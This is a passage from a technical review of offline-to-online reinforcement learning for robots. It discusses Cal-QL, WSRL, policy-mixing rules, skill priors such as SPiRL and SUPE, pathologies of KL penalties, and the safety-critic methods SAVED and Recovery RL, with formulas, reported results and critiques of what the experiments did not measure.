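| IQL, which stays close to recorded actions | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then a standard online algorithm without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL started no better than the other methods, so its advantage came from online training. On the pen-spinning task, for example, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The third row shows that dropping the pessimism after offline training can be worse than keeping it.

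The theory behind the method splits regret over $K$ rounds of fine-tuning into two parts:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\star}(s_0) - \max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\right]$$

$V^{\star}$ is the best possible return, $V^{\pi_k}$ is the true return of the policy in round $k$, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The right-hand sum measures overestimation, which a pessimistic critic keeps small. The left-hand sum grows when ratings are too low, and the floor limits it to roughly the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's, so the guarantee is tightest when the demonstrator was nearly optimal.

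An experiment with two maze data sets fits this account. One contained runs from a scripted controller that always started and ended in the same places. On that data set, CQL's performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. The other covered the maze broadly, and both methods behaved almost identically on it because the critic's ratings were already above the floor. Narrow collections of good runs are common in robotics, so the case where Cal-QL helps most is realistic.

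### WSRL throws the recordings away

Cal-QL keeps mixing recordings into its training batches during fine-tuning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the agent keeps only the trained networks, in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. With a large data set, continued training on the recordings is slow and takes a lot of compute, and the pessimism that goes with it can limit the agent's final performance.

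At first, removing the recordings hurt performance badly. On a kitchen task in which a simulated arm has to complete four jobs, CQL and IQL fell to a success rate of nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL fell and recovered but hardly improved on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the agent may still recover, and "forgetting" if it destroys the pre-trained behaviour so thoroughly that recovery is nearly impossible.

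Their explanation adds a second mechanism to the one in the example above, where the episode ended and the real reward corrected the new action's rating. Most steps in a long task bring no such correction. Suppose the agent takes a step with no reward and arrives in an unfamiliar state where the critic rates the next action at $-20$. The Bellman target is then $0.99 \times (-20) = -19.8$, even if the step was good. The critic fits this target closely, so its measured error on new data is small even as low values spread to more states. If training keeps the CQL penalty, it pushes the ratings of untried actions lower still. Including recordings in the batch slows this spread, and Zhou and colleagues found that the critic's values diverged further as they reduced the recorded share from 25% to zero.

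Their own method, Warm-Start RL or WSRL, prevents the spiral with a short phase of data collection:

1. Offline training, usually with Cal-QL, produces a policy and a critic, which initialise the online agent. The recordings play no further part.
2. The pre-trained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps and fills the empty replay buffer. Neither network trains during this warm-up.
3. An ordinary online actor-critic algorithm takes over, with no pessimistic penalty and no pull towards recorded actions. It uses ten critics and layer normalisation, as RLPD does, and makes four critic updates per step.

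The warm-up transitions resemble the old recordings, so the critic's ratings for them are less pessimistic and its Bellman targets are more sensible. These transitions also come from the policy the agent is about to improve. On kitchen tasks, filling the buffer with random actions helped hardly more than leaving it empty, so the method needs suitable data, not just more of it. Zhou and colleagues report that the warm-up worked better than loading the same number of old recordings. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short for stable training, while 20,000 steps slowed improvement on one kitchen task.

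WSRL usually learned faster than Cal-QL and reached higher final performance, even when Cal-QL kept the full data set and had the same number of critics and updates. It also outperformed RLPD with the recordings, although RLPD made four updates per step instead of the twenty that Ball and colleagues used. The comparison therefore shows that WSRL makes better use of a given amount of computation, but more updates might let RLPD close some or all of the gap.

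How much each pre-trained network contributed depended on the data. Starting from the trained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks. The trained critic helped most in the mazes, where broad recordings had given it good estimates, and added little on some other tasks. The choice of offline algorithm mattered less. On three kitchen tasks, critics from IQL, CQL and Cal-QL worked about equally well as starting points.

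In the real-robot test, an arm had to insert a plastic block with pegs into a frame. The offline data were about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality, saved from an earlier online run. After offline training alone, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. WSRL then needed 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of online training to reach 20 out of 20. SERL, a robot-learning system built on RLPD, had the same data but succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes. With SERL, the arm often drifted to positions outside the data and stalled there.

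The difference is large, but it comes from one task, and 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. SERL also had no human demonstrations or corrections, which accounted for much of the success in the HIL-SERL experiments. The result suggests that pre-training is most valuable when the recordings are mediocre and no one is available to help.

### The drop that remains

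WSRL shortens the initial drop in performance but does not remove it. Zhou and colleagues tested the agent every 2,000 steps and found that its performance fell after the warm-up, then recovered much faster than with CQL or Cal-QL. Freezing the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic adjusted only postponed the drop. During the drop, WSRL's policy stayed close to the pre-trained one in the states the agent was visiting, so Zhou and colleagues classify the drop as unlearning rather than forgetting.

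They also argue that no method can rule out such a drop in every environment once the recordings are gone. If a tiny change in action can change the reward abruptly, even a sensible first update may ruin the return. This is a fair point about algorithms in general, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to fine-tune a working robot. A robot that has been reliable for months could become unreliable for its first thousand steps of further training, and a few broken parts may be worse than slow learning. Cal-QL and WSRL have no separate safety cost, and their experiments measured success and return, so they do not show whether accidents rise during the drop.

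The warm-up is easier to defend in this respect because its policy does not change. A developer can measure beforehand how often that policy fails and decide whether 5,000 steps of it are acceptable, which is not possible for the policies that follow.

### When the robot itself has changed

In the experiments so far, the online task was the same as the recorded one. Conservative training can cause a different problem if the robot has changed since the recordings. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, studied faults in which a joint receives a different torque from the one the policy commands.

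Suppose a worn motor delivers only 60% of its commanded torque. To get a torque of 1.0, the policy has to command about 1.67. If every recorded command lay between 0.9 and 1.1, a method that holds the policy close to the data will keep it away from 1.67. Ayabe and colleagues state that offline training cannot be expected to learn the compensation when the necessary action lies outside the region that the constraint allows. This limitation does not apply to data that already include such compensation.

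One approach trains a policy offline on normal data while keeping its actions close to the recorded ones, then removes that constraint and fine-tunes the policy online with deliberately disturbed torques. Before fine-tuning, a search looks for the disturbances that harm the pre-trained policy's performance most, and fine-tuning applies them in some of the episodes. On simulated legged robots, this made the policies more robust to faults than offline training alone, and it converged faster than training from scratch. Steadily increasing the disturbances harmed performance under normal conditions, but adapting them to the policy's progress reduced that harm. The approach relies on a simulator, however, because using it on a real robot would mean causing the faults that the developer wants to avoid.

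### Letting a fixed policy propose actions

If changing the pre-trained policy could make it worse, a developer can keep it fixed. In each state, the offline policy then proposes an action $a_{\text{off}}$, an online policy produces its own output $a_{\text{on}}$, and a rule determines what the robot does. The agent can't unlearn the fixed policy, although the rule may stop using it.

Zhou and colleagues describe one such rule, Jump-Start RL, and Bhatt and colleagues describe and test three others. IBRL stands for imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, and CHEQ stands for contextualised hybrid ensemble Q-learning. The example column assumes that the offline policy proposes a speed of 0.4, the online policy proposes 0.8, and the critic rates these at 5 and 6. For the residual policy, the online output is instead a correction of 0.05.

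| Method | Action that the robot carries out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jump-Start RL | $a_{\text{off}}$ for the first $h$ steps of an episode, then $a_{\text{on}}$ | 0.4 before the switch, 0.8 after |
| IBRL | Whichever of $a_{\text{off}}$ and $a_{\text{on}}$ has the higher $Q(s,a)$ | 0.8 |
| Residual policy | $a_{\text{off}} + a_{\text{on}}$ | 0.45 |
| CHEQ | $(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{off}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{on}}$ | 0.48 if $\lambda = 0.2$ |

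**Jump-Start RL** helps when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. Suppose that in the ten-choice task, the offline policy chooses correctly nine times in ten. If it makes the first nine choices and an untrained policy guesses the last one, the run succeeds with probability $0.9^9 \times 0.5$, or about one time in five, compared with one in 1,024 if all ten choices are random. Once the agent has learned the last choice, it can take over earlier in the episode. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the offline policy initially started half of the episodes, acting for about 100 steps on average, and the share of episodes it started fell to zero over 100,000 steps.

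Zhou and colleagues also gave Jump-Start RL's online policy the pre-trained weights to make the comparison harder for WSRL. Jump-Start RL matched WSRL on the robot-hand tasks but did much worse in the mazes and the kitchen. They suspect this is because it discards the pre-trained critic. The switch from the offline policy to the online one is another weak point, because it may happen when the robot is in a delicate position, such as halfway through a grasp, that the online policy has never encountered.

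**IBRL** decides at every step and not once per episode:

$$a_{\text{mix}} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_{\text{off}},\, a_{\text{on}}\}} Q(s,a)$$

It applies the same choice when it computes the Bellman target, so the critic can learn how well the agent would do if it used the offline policy's action in the next state. With a perfect critic, the chosen action would always be at least as good as the offline policy's proposal. Early in training, however, the critic is inaccurate and the choice is close to arbitrary, so Bhatt and colleagues suggest starting from a pre-trained critic.

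Overrating remains a problem even then. If the speed of 0.8 in the example is really worth 1, the robot still carries it out, because the critic rates it at 6 and the offline policy's action at 5. The offline policy is fixed and only proposes actions, so it cannot block this choice. IBRL also compares the two proposals by expected reward alone, so it will choose a fast, risky movement over a slow, safe one if the critic predicts a higher reward for the risky one.

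**Residual policies** start closest to the offline behaviour. The developer sets the last layer of the online network to zero, so the first corrections are close to zero and the robot at first does roughly what the offline policy proposes. The online network also receives each proposal as an input so that it can correct it. In tests by Bhatt and colleagues, residual policies learned faster than IBRL and CHEQ when each method was the only use of the offline data, and they typically performed best at the beginning.

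Corrections work well when the offline policy is nearly right, for example when it always stops a centimetre short of the socket. If the offline policy reaches for the wrong object, the correction has to cancel the whole movement and supply a different one. This may be impossible if the developer has limited the size of corrections to keep the robot predictable. The offline policy also has to keep running after training ends, because the correction is useless without it.

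**CHEQ** uses disagreement between several critics as a warning sign. Each critic rates the online policy's action, and the weight of that action shrinks as the ratings spread out:

$$\lambda \propto \frac{1}{\text{Var}_i\left[Q_i(s, a_{\text{on}})\right]}$$

Bhatt and colleagues kept the online policy's weight, $\lambda$, between 0.2 and 1, so that policy always had some influence and could take over completely. The networks received $\lambda$ as part of the state, because the same output from the online policy leads to different movements at different values of $\lambda$.

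An average of two reasonable actions can be a bad one. If the offline policy steers left around an obstacle at $-1$ and the online policy steers right at $+1$, equal weights give 0, and the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Critics can also agree and all be wrong, in which case the rule relies on the online action when it shouldn't. In the simulated tests, CHEQ by itself learned no more efficiently than the same online algorithm without any offline data, while IBRL and residual policies both brought gains.

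These results come from three random seeds per setting and from tasks with frequent rewards, on which the plain algorithm could already learn. The demonstrations were also plentiful and nearly expert, with 5,000 to 10,000 runs per task, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules perform with a weak offline policy. More importantly, Bhatt and colleagues measured learning speed and success but not violations, so their comparison leaves open the possibility that CHEQ's reliance on the offline policy in uncertain states reduces accidents without speeding up learning.

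### A behaviour prior without demonstrations

All of these methods are limited by the offline data they use. For that reason, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no offline data in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*. Despite its name, their method uses no expert either. It learns the prior from the agent's own replay buffer while the agent trains.

A generative network learns to reproduce the actions in the buffer, with an extra loss term that favours actions to which the critic gives high ratings. For each state in a training batch, the network generates ten candidate actions, and the critic picks the best. The policy then trains on the usual critic objective plus a pull towards that action:

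$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_s\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right] + \mu g\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\|\pi(s)-\tilde{a}\|^2\right]$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the selected action. The factor $g$ is larger when the two terms would move the policy in different directions. The weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 3% every 20,000 steps, which leaves about 5% of it after two million. The formula closely resembles the imitation loss with a falling weight, except that the target comes from the agent's own experience and not from a demonstrator.

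Gao and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated control tasks. On eight of them, they report an average gain of 51.2% over TD3, the standard online algorithm they built it on, after 200,000 steps. Most of that gain came from two tasks, a hopping robot, where the score was about 3.5 times TD3's, and a walking robot, where it was more than twice TD3's. The average gain on the other six was only about 6%, and the method scored lower than TD3 on two of them. After two million steps, the average gain across the eight tasks was 26%, and the method scored higher than TD3 on all of them.

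The experiments compared the method only with online algorithms, so they don't show that a prior of this kind can replace demonstrations. Such a prior is an option when no demonstrations are available. But in the first minutes of training, the buffer holds little except the agent's own poor attempts, and a prior learned from them cannot steer the robot away from dangers it has not yet encountered.

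## Learning skills from offline data and exploring with them

The methods so far choose a new motor command at every step, and most of them need recordings of the task the agent must learn. Robots also produce a lot of data on other tasks, often without rewards. These recordings rarely contain a solution to the new task, but they contain pieces of one, such as reaching for a handle or passing through a doorway. A skill is one such piece, a short action sequence that a model stores as a single latent vector (a short list of numbers) and decodes when the robot executes it.

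With ten-step skills, an agent makes 100 choices in a 1,000-step task instead of 1,000. Information about rewards also has to pass back through fewer choices. If the agent discounts once per choice with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the end of the task has a discounted value of 0.37 at the start, compared with 0.00004 if it discounts at every step. But each choice is harder, because there are far more ten-step sequences than single actions, and most of them are useless in any given state. The agent therefore needs some indication of which skills are worth trying.

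### How SPiRL trains a skill model

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, learned both the skills and this indication from the same recordings. Their method, SPiRL, trains three networks:

- The encoder reads $H$ consecutive actions from a recording and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a ten-dimensional latent vector $z$.
- The decoder receives a sample of $z$ and tries to reproduce the $H$ actions.
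- The skill prior sees only the state in which the sequence begins, and predicts which values of $z$ are likely there.

In a simulated kitchen, one of the test environments, each command to the robot arm consists of nine numbers, so a ten-step skill would compress 90 numbers into ten.

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{H}\|a_i - \hat{a}_i\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \mathbf{a})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\lfloor q(z \mid \mathbf{a})\rfloor\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big)$$

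Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the recorded action sequence, $\hat{a}_i$ the decoder's reconstruction of action $i$, $q$ the encoder's output and $p$ the skill prior. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z)]$, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $q$ puts more probability where $p$ puts little.

The squared error makes the decoder reproduce the recorded actions. On its own, it would let the encoder scatter skills across the latent space, leaving gaps that decode to meaningless actions. The second term prevents this by pulling the encoder's output towards a standard normal distribution. If this term's weight $\beta$ were too large, different skills would become indistinguishable, so it is kept small, at 0.01 in two environments and 0.0005 in the kitchen.

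The last term trains the skill prior to predict the encoder's output from the state alone. The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ stop this term from changing the encoder. Otherwise, the encoder could make skills easier to predict by discarding information about them. The term is large whenever the data contains a skill to which the prior assigns low probability, so if half of the recorded robots turned left at a junction and half turned right, the prior has to cover both turns. A Gaussian also covers the values in between, but Pertsch and colleagues found that more flexible distributions worked no better.

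### Choosing skills online

Once the agent starts on the new task, the decoder stays fixed and a high-level policy learns to choose skills:

1. The policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ picks a latent vector for the current state.
2. The decoder turns it into $H$ actions, and the robot carries them all out.
3. The agent adds up the rewards from these steps into $\tilde{r}$ and stores $(s, z, \tilde{r}, s')$ in its replay buffer, where $s'$ is the state after the last action.
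4. An off-policy actor-critic algorithm trains on these transitions as if $z$ were a single action.

SPiRL builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that pays the policy a bonus for entropy, or randomness, so that it keeps exploring. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty. If $U$ is the uniform distribution over a range of actions of size $|A|$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,U) = \log|A| - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

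so a policy with higher entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is simply closer to choosing uniformly at random. SPiRL replaces the uniform distribution with the skill prior:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \tilde{r}(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(z \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The agent now explores by trying skills that the recordings show in states like its current one. When its gripper holds a kettle, for example, it is more likely to try lifting than sweeping. If the recordings show many different skills in a state, the prior is wide and the policy can vary its choice with little penalty. The penalty for choosing a different skill is larger if they show only one.

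The policy starts with the prior's weights, so the penalty is close to zero at first. Training then adjusts the penalty's weight $\alpha$ to keep the average divergence near a target, raising it when the policy strays further and lowering it when the policy stays closer. The target was 1 for maze navigation and 5 for robot manipulation. This penalty allows a roughly constant departure from the data throughout training, whereas many imitation losses fade on a schedule.

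### What SPiRL achieved in 2020

Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on three simulated tasks, with three random seeds each. The recordings came from related but different tasks.

| Task | Recordings | New task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 runs through small random mazes | Reach a goal in a maze four times larger, with a reward only near the goal | SPiRL learned to reach the goal; no other method reached it during training |
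| Block stacking | 37,000 scripted runs with five blocks | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible | 3.5 blocks on average, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative |
| Kitchen | 400 runs by human operators | Complete four jobs in an order absent from the data | In example runs, SPiRL completed all four jobs, a prior over single actions two, and skills without a prior one |

Comparisons with alternatives help show why SPiRL worked. Skills without a prior did no better on the manipulation tasks than learning from scratch, because the agent had too many skills to try. A prior over single actions performed about as well as a cloned policy but failed at longer tasks. Without the KL penalty, a policy that started from the skill prior and trained with the ordinary entropy bonus soon drifted away from the prior and learned much more slowly.

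Bad data reduced the benefit. SPiRL stacked 2.0 blocks when half of the stacking data had random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters did, which was fewer than the best alternative stacked with clean data. Mediocre data did less harm in the maze, where the recordings came from a cloned policy that hit the walls an average of 2.5 times per run, while the original expert never did. The agent still learned to reach a distant goal in every test within a million steps, while an agent without the prior hadn't reached it after three million.

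The experiment measured how often the agent reached the goal but not how often it hit a wall, so the result is about learning speed rather than safety. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that a prior learned from human driving could keep exploration away from dangerous manoeuvres, but they leave this to future work. It would depend on the drivers, since the prior gives higher probability to whatever is common in the data, including any bad habits. Two later methods, SAFER and SSkP, train skill models to tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

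### Adding demonstrations of the task

SPiRL's prior reflects what robots tend to do in a state, whatever the task. In the kitchen, it may steer the robot towards opening the microwave even if the task is to switch on the light. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (Pertsch, Lee and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a small set of demonstrations of the new task. Its method, SkiLD, first learns skills and a prior from the large data set, as SPiRL does. The encoder then identifies the skills in the demonstrations, and another network, called the skill posterior, $q_\zeta(z \mid s)$, learns to predict them from the state.

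The skill posterior is reliable only near the demonstrations. SkiLD therefore trains a classifier $D(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the general data, and uses it to divide the penalty:

$$J_t = \tilde{r}_t - \alpha_q\, D(s_t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q_\zeta) - \alpha\,\big(1 - D(s_t)\big)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

If $\alpha_q = \alpha$, the pull towards the demonstrated skills has nine times the weight of the pull towards the general prior at $D(s) = 0.9$. At $D(s) = 0.1$ the ratio is reversed. The reward $\tilde{r}_t$ also includes a bonus proportional to $\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))$, which is about $+2.2$ in the first case and $-2.2$ in the second, before weighting. This bonus encourages an agent that has strayed from the demonstrations to return to states like those they cover.

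SkiLD used 5 demonstrations for a maze, 20 for the kitchen and 50 for a simulated office-cleaning task. It learned all three tasks faster than SPiRL and than earlier methods that used only the demonstrations. In the kitchen, an agent that followed the skill posterior in every state failed because the posterior was wrong in some of them. An agent that used only the bonus, without the posterior, also failed.

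The demonstrations were not always worth collecting. Pertsch and colleagues compared two kitchen tasks, one similar to the general data and one dissimilar. On the similar task, SPiRL, which used no demonstrations, learned about as efficiently as SkiLD. It struggled on the dissimilar task because it could not earn the reward while staying close to the prior.

### Using the same recordings twice

SPiRL discards its recordings after learning skills from them, although they also show where each skill led. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SUPE, a method that reuses its recordings. SUPE learns four-step skills, then turns each four-step segment of the recordings into a training example for the high-level policy.

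The start and end states are already in the recording, and the encoder supplies the skill $\hat{z}$ that connects them. Only the reward is missing, so SUPE fills in an optimistic guess:

$$\hat{r} = r_\zeta(s, \hat{z}) + \alpha\,\|g_\phi(s,\hat{z}) - \bar{g}(s,\hat{z})\|^2$$

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a novelty bonus weighted by $\alpha$. The network $\bar{g}$ is randomly initialized and fixed, while $g_\phi$ learns to match its output on the states and skills that the agent has tried online. The match remains poor for anything the agent has not tried, so the bonus remains high there. The high-level policy and critic then train with RLPD, using these examples as the offline half of each batch.

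Suppose an old recording leads to a distant corner of a maze that the agent has never visited. The last segments of the recording then carry a large bonus. Bellman updates pass this value back along the recorded route, which gives the agent both an incentive to visit the corner and a sequence of skills that leads there.

In simulated mazes, Wilcoxson and colleagues counted how many steps a four-legged robot took to first find a hidden goal. The averages below cover 12 combinations of maze and goal, with eight runs each. Runs that never found the goal count as 300,000 steps, so the larger averages underestimate the steps needed.

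| | No recordings in online training | Recordings in online training |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 190,000 | 46,000 |
| Pre-trained skills | 80,000 | 25,000 (SUPE) |

Replaying the recordings helped more than learning skills from them, and doing both worked best. The difference was bigger on harder tasks. With a simulated humanoid in the larger mazes, SUPE was the only method with any success by the end of training.

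But the type of skill matters a lot. HILP, another method, learns skills that move the agent in different directions through a learned representation of its surroundings. With HILP skills alone, the robot needed 210,000 steps on average to find the goal, slightly more than with no offline data. But when combined with replayed recordings, HILP skills beat SUPE's usual skills on a soccer task and on a task with drawers, windows and locks.

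All of these results concern sample efficiency. The novelty bonus does not depend on whether a new state is dangerous, so an unlabelled recording of a robot falling down the stairs could attract the agent as much as a recording of an unexplored room.

### What an agent gives up by using skills

A fixed decoder can produce only the movements it learned from the data. If the recordings show a robot pushing objects but never lifting them, there may be no value of $z$ that makes the robot lift one. More online training doesn't solve this, because the high-level policy can only choose among the decoder's skills. The same limit can stop an agent from behaving more safely than the robots in its data. If every recorded robot approached objects quickly, the agent may be unable to approach them slowly, even after it has learned that speed causes collisions.

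In maze tests, SUPE coped better with missing data than with poor-quality movements. With only 5% of the trajectories, it eventually reached the same success rate as with all of them. Removing all data near the goal slowed learning but did not lower the final result. But when the data came from a robot that changed direction at random every ten steps and moved with a lot of noise, every skill-based method failed completely. Performance without skills declined more gradually as the data got worse. A robot can use its walking skills in parts of the maze that nobody recorded, but only if it has learned a useful way to walk.

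Developers could fine-tune the decoder along with the policy. Pertsch and colleagues kept it fixed for simplicity, and they cite earlier work in which training both levels together could be unstable. During joint training, the effect of each skill changes while the high-level policy is still learning to use it.

Skills also delay the agent's reaction to surprises. In SPiRL, the decoder produces all of a skill's actions from $z$ alone, and the policy doesn't choose again until the robot has finished them. Suppose the robot carries out ten actions a second, and a person steps in front of it just after it has finished the first action of a ten-step skill. The skill runs for another 0.9 seconds, so at half a metre per second the robot travels 45 centimetres before the policy can respond.

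SkiLD and SUPE reduce the delay with a decoder that receives the current state at every step. This decoder can correct a grasp when the cup moves slightly, but it can't switch from the grasp to a different skill, and its corrections are only as good as those in the data. In SPiRL's tests, however, a decoder that received the state only at the start of a skill did not improve learning and sometimes slowed it.

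Longer skills leave the agent fewer decisions to make, which helps in a task of 1,000 steps but gives it too little control in a short one. In SUPE's tests, four-step skills worked best overall, but eight-step skills worked better on the soccer and kitchen tasks. *CEIP* (2022) reports that SkiLD's usual ten-step skills were too long for a reaching task with 40 steps per episode, where the agent would have had only four choices.

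### When the reference policy is overconfident

The KL penalty can itself slow learning if the reference distribution is too narrow. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this problem for penalties towards a cloned policy over single actions. Similar penalties are common in the training of language models. If both policies are Gaussian with a one-dimensional action, the divergence is

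$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the online policy's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ those of the cloned reference. Suppose the online policy's mean differs from the reference's by 0.2. Counting only the term with the means, the penalty is $0.04 / (2 \times 0.1^2) = 2$ if the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same difference costs 200. The gradient of this term, which pulls the policy back, grows from 20 to 2,000 and can easily drown out the reward.

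A low-variance reference policy makes sense in states where the expert always did the same thing. However, behaviour cloning trains the network only on recorded states, and nothing in its loss raises the network's variance elsewhere. When Rudner and colleagues cloned demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. The penalty for deviating from the reference was therefore largest in states where the reference had no data.

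They then tested the effect of variance alone by taking a reference whose mean action achieved 60% of the best possible performance and fixing its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. The cloned policies in the main experiments had a minimum variance of about 0.01 and still caused trouble. Averaging several networks did not fully solve the problem either.

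Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process as the reference. This model compares a new state with the recorded ones and becomes less certain as they become less similar. In the simplest case, with one recorded state, no noise and a maximum variance of 1, the variance is

$$\sigma_0^2(s) = 1 - k(s, s_1)^2$$

where $k$ measures similarity to the recorded state $s_1$, from 0 to 1. At a similarity of 0.5 the variance is 0.75, and far away it approaches 1. A difference of 0.2 then costs only 0.02. The policy stays close to the expert near the demonstrations and can follow the reward elsewhere.

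The strongest evidence for this remedy is an experiment on the door task in which every reference had the same mean and only the variance differed. The mean actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. The online policy reached at most 20% with variances from neural networks, and later got worse, but it reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance. The improvement therefore cannot be due to better mean actions. In the main comparison, the full method needed 100,000 interactions to reach a stable success rate of 90%, and AWAC, an earlier method, needed four times as many. On a simulated running robot, one demonstration worked as well as 15.

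A Gaussian process is slower than a neural network because the computation needed to evaluate it grows with the square of the number of recorded points. On the running task, a training epoch took 16 seconds with 1,000 points and 47 seconds with 15,000, compared with 12 seconds for a neural network. The experiments used compact descriptions of the state, and Rudner and colleagues say learning from camera images needs further work.

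The remedy is designed to speed up learning and may conflict with safety. A wide reference encourages the agent to experiment in unfamiliar states, which may be the dangerous ones on a real robot. Keeping the old reference isn't cautious either, because it pulls the robot towards an arbitrary action in those states. Neither reference contains information about harm, and the experiments did not count safety violations.

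Skill priors can have the same problem. Wilcoxson and colleagues tried SPiRL's KL penalty in SUPE and found it unstable in the kitchen, where the prior's standard deviation was very small in some states. In three mazes, SUPE learned no faster at first with the penalty than with an ordinary entropy bonus and ended with a lower success rate, so they dropped the penalty.

This seems to contradict SPiRL's tests, in which the entropy bonus slowed learning. The results probably differ because SUPE gets guidance from elsewhere. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) lists three ways offline priors can shape online training, which are setting its starting point, changing its objective and supplying extra experience. SPiRL's skill prior sets the starting point and changes the objective, while SUPE relies on the extra experience and adds a novelty bonus. An agent that can't replay its recordings, for example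 because their owner shared only the trained networks, may still need the penalty.

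## Predicting failures and recovering from them with models trained offline

Skill priors and cloned policies don't distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. Another group of methods trains a model to predict safety violations and overrides the agent's action when the predicted risk is too high.

### SAVED plans a way back

An early version worked by planning. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, gave a robot a set of slow but successful demonstrations and a function, written by the user, that checks whether a state breaks a constraint. The demonstrations train five neural networks to predict the next state, and a value function to estimate how long the robot still needs to reach the goal. Before every action, SAVED goes through these steps:

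1. It samples many sequences of actions and simulates each one several times with the learned networks.
2. It discards a sequence if too many of its simulated runs break the constraint. The user sets the tolerance.
3. It discards a sequence if any of its simulated runs ends far from every state in the "safe set", which contains the states of earlier successful runs.
4. It picks the remaining sequence with the shortest predicted time to the goal, carries out the first action, and plans again.

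The third step lets the robot explore unfamiliar states as long as it has a plan for getting back to familiar ones. Each new success adds states to the safe set, so the robot can gradually find faster routes than the demonstrator's.

SAVED never violated a constraint in four simulated navigation tasks, and its success rate was much lower without the safe set. On a da Vinci surgical robot, it learned from 100 demonstrations to do one arm's part in tying a knot. The arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. Over 75% of attempts succeeded during about an hour of training. The final controller tied the knot in all 20 trials and took about 22 time steps on average, compared with 34 for the demonstrations. SAVED occasionally violated the constraint during training on the real robot, where the tolerance allowed plans that broke the constraint in up to a fifth of their simulated runs.

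SAVED doesn't need recorded failures because the user defines failure in code. A rule about distance from a path is easy to code, but a rule such as "the block is about to topple" is much harder when the robot has only a camera image. The method also needs a known goal and nearly the same starting position every time.

### Recovery RL learns what danger looks like

A year later, much of the same team replaced the planner's safety check with a learned one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the work between three models. A task policy proposes actions to maximize reward, regardless of safety. A safety critic, first trained on recorded violations, estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.

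The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

$c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1-c_t)$ removes everything after a violation because the episode ends there. When $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the value is the probability of ever committing a violation. The safety critic learns from this equation in the same way that an ordinary critic learns from the Bellman target.

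In one of the test tasks, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. Suppose the task policy proposes a quick grab. There is a 40% chance that a block topples at the next step, and if none does, the remaining risk is 0.1. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.75$, one of the published settings for this task, the risk of the grab is

$$0.75 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.1) = 0.345$$

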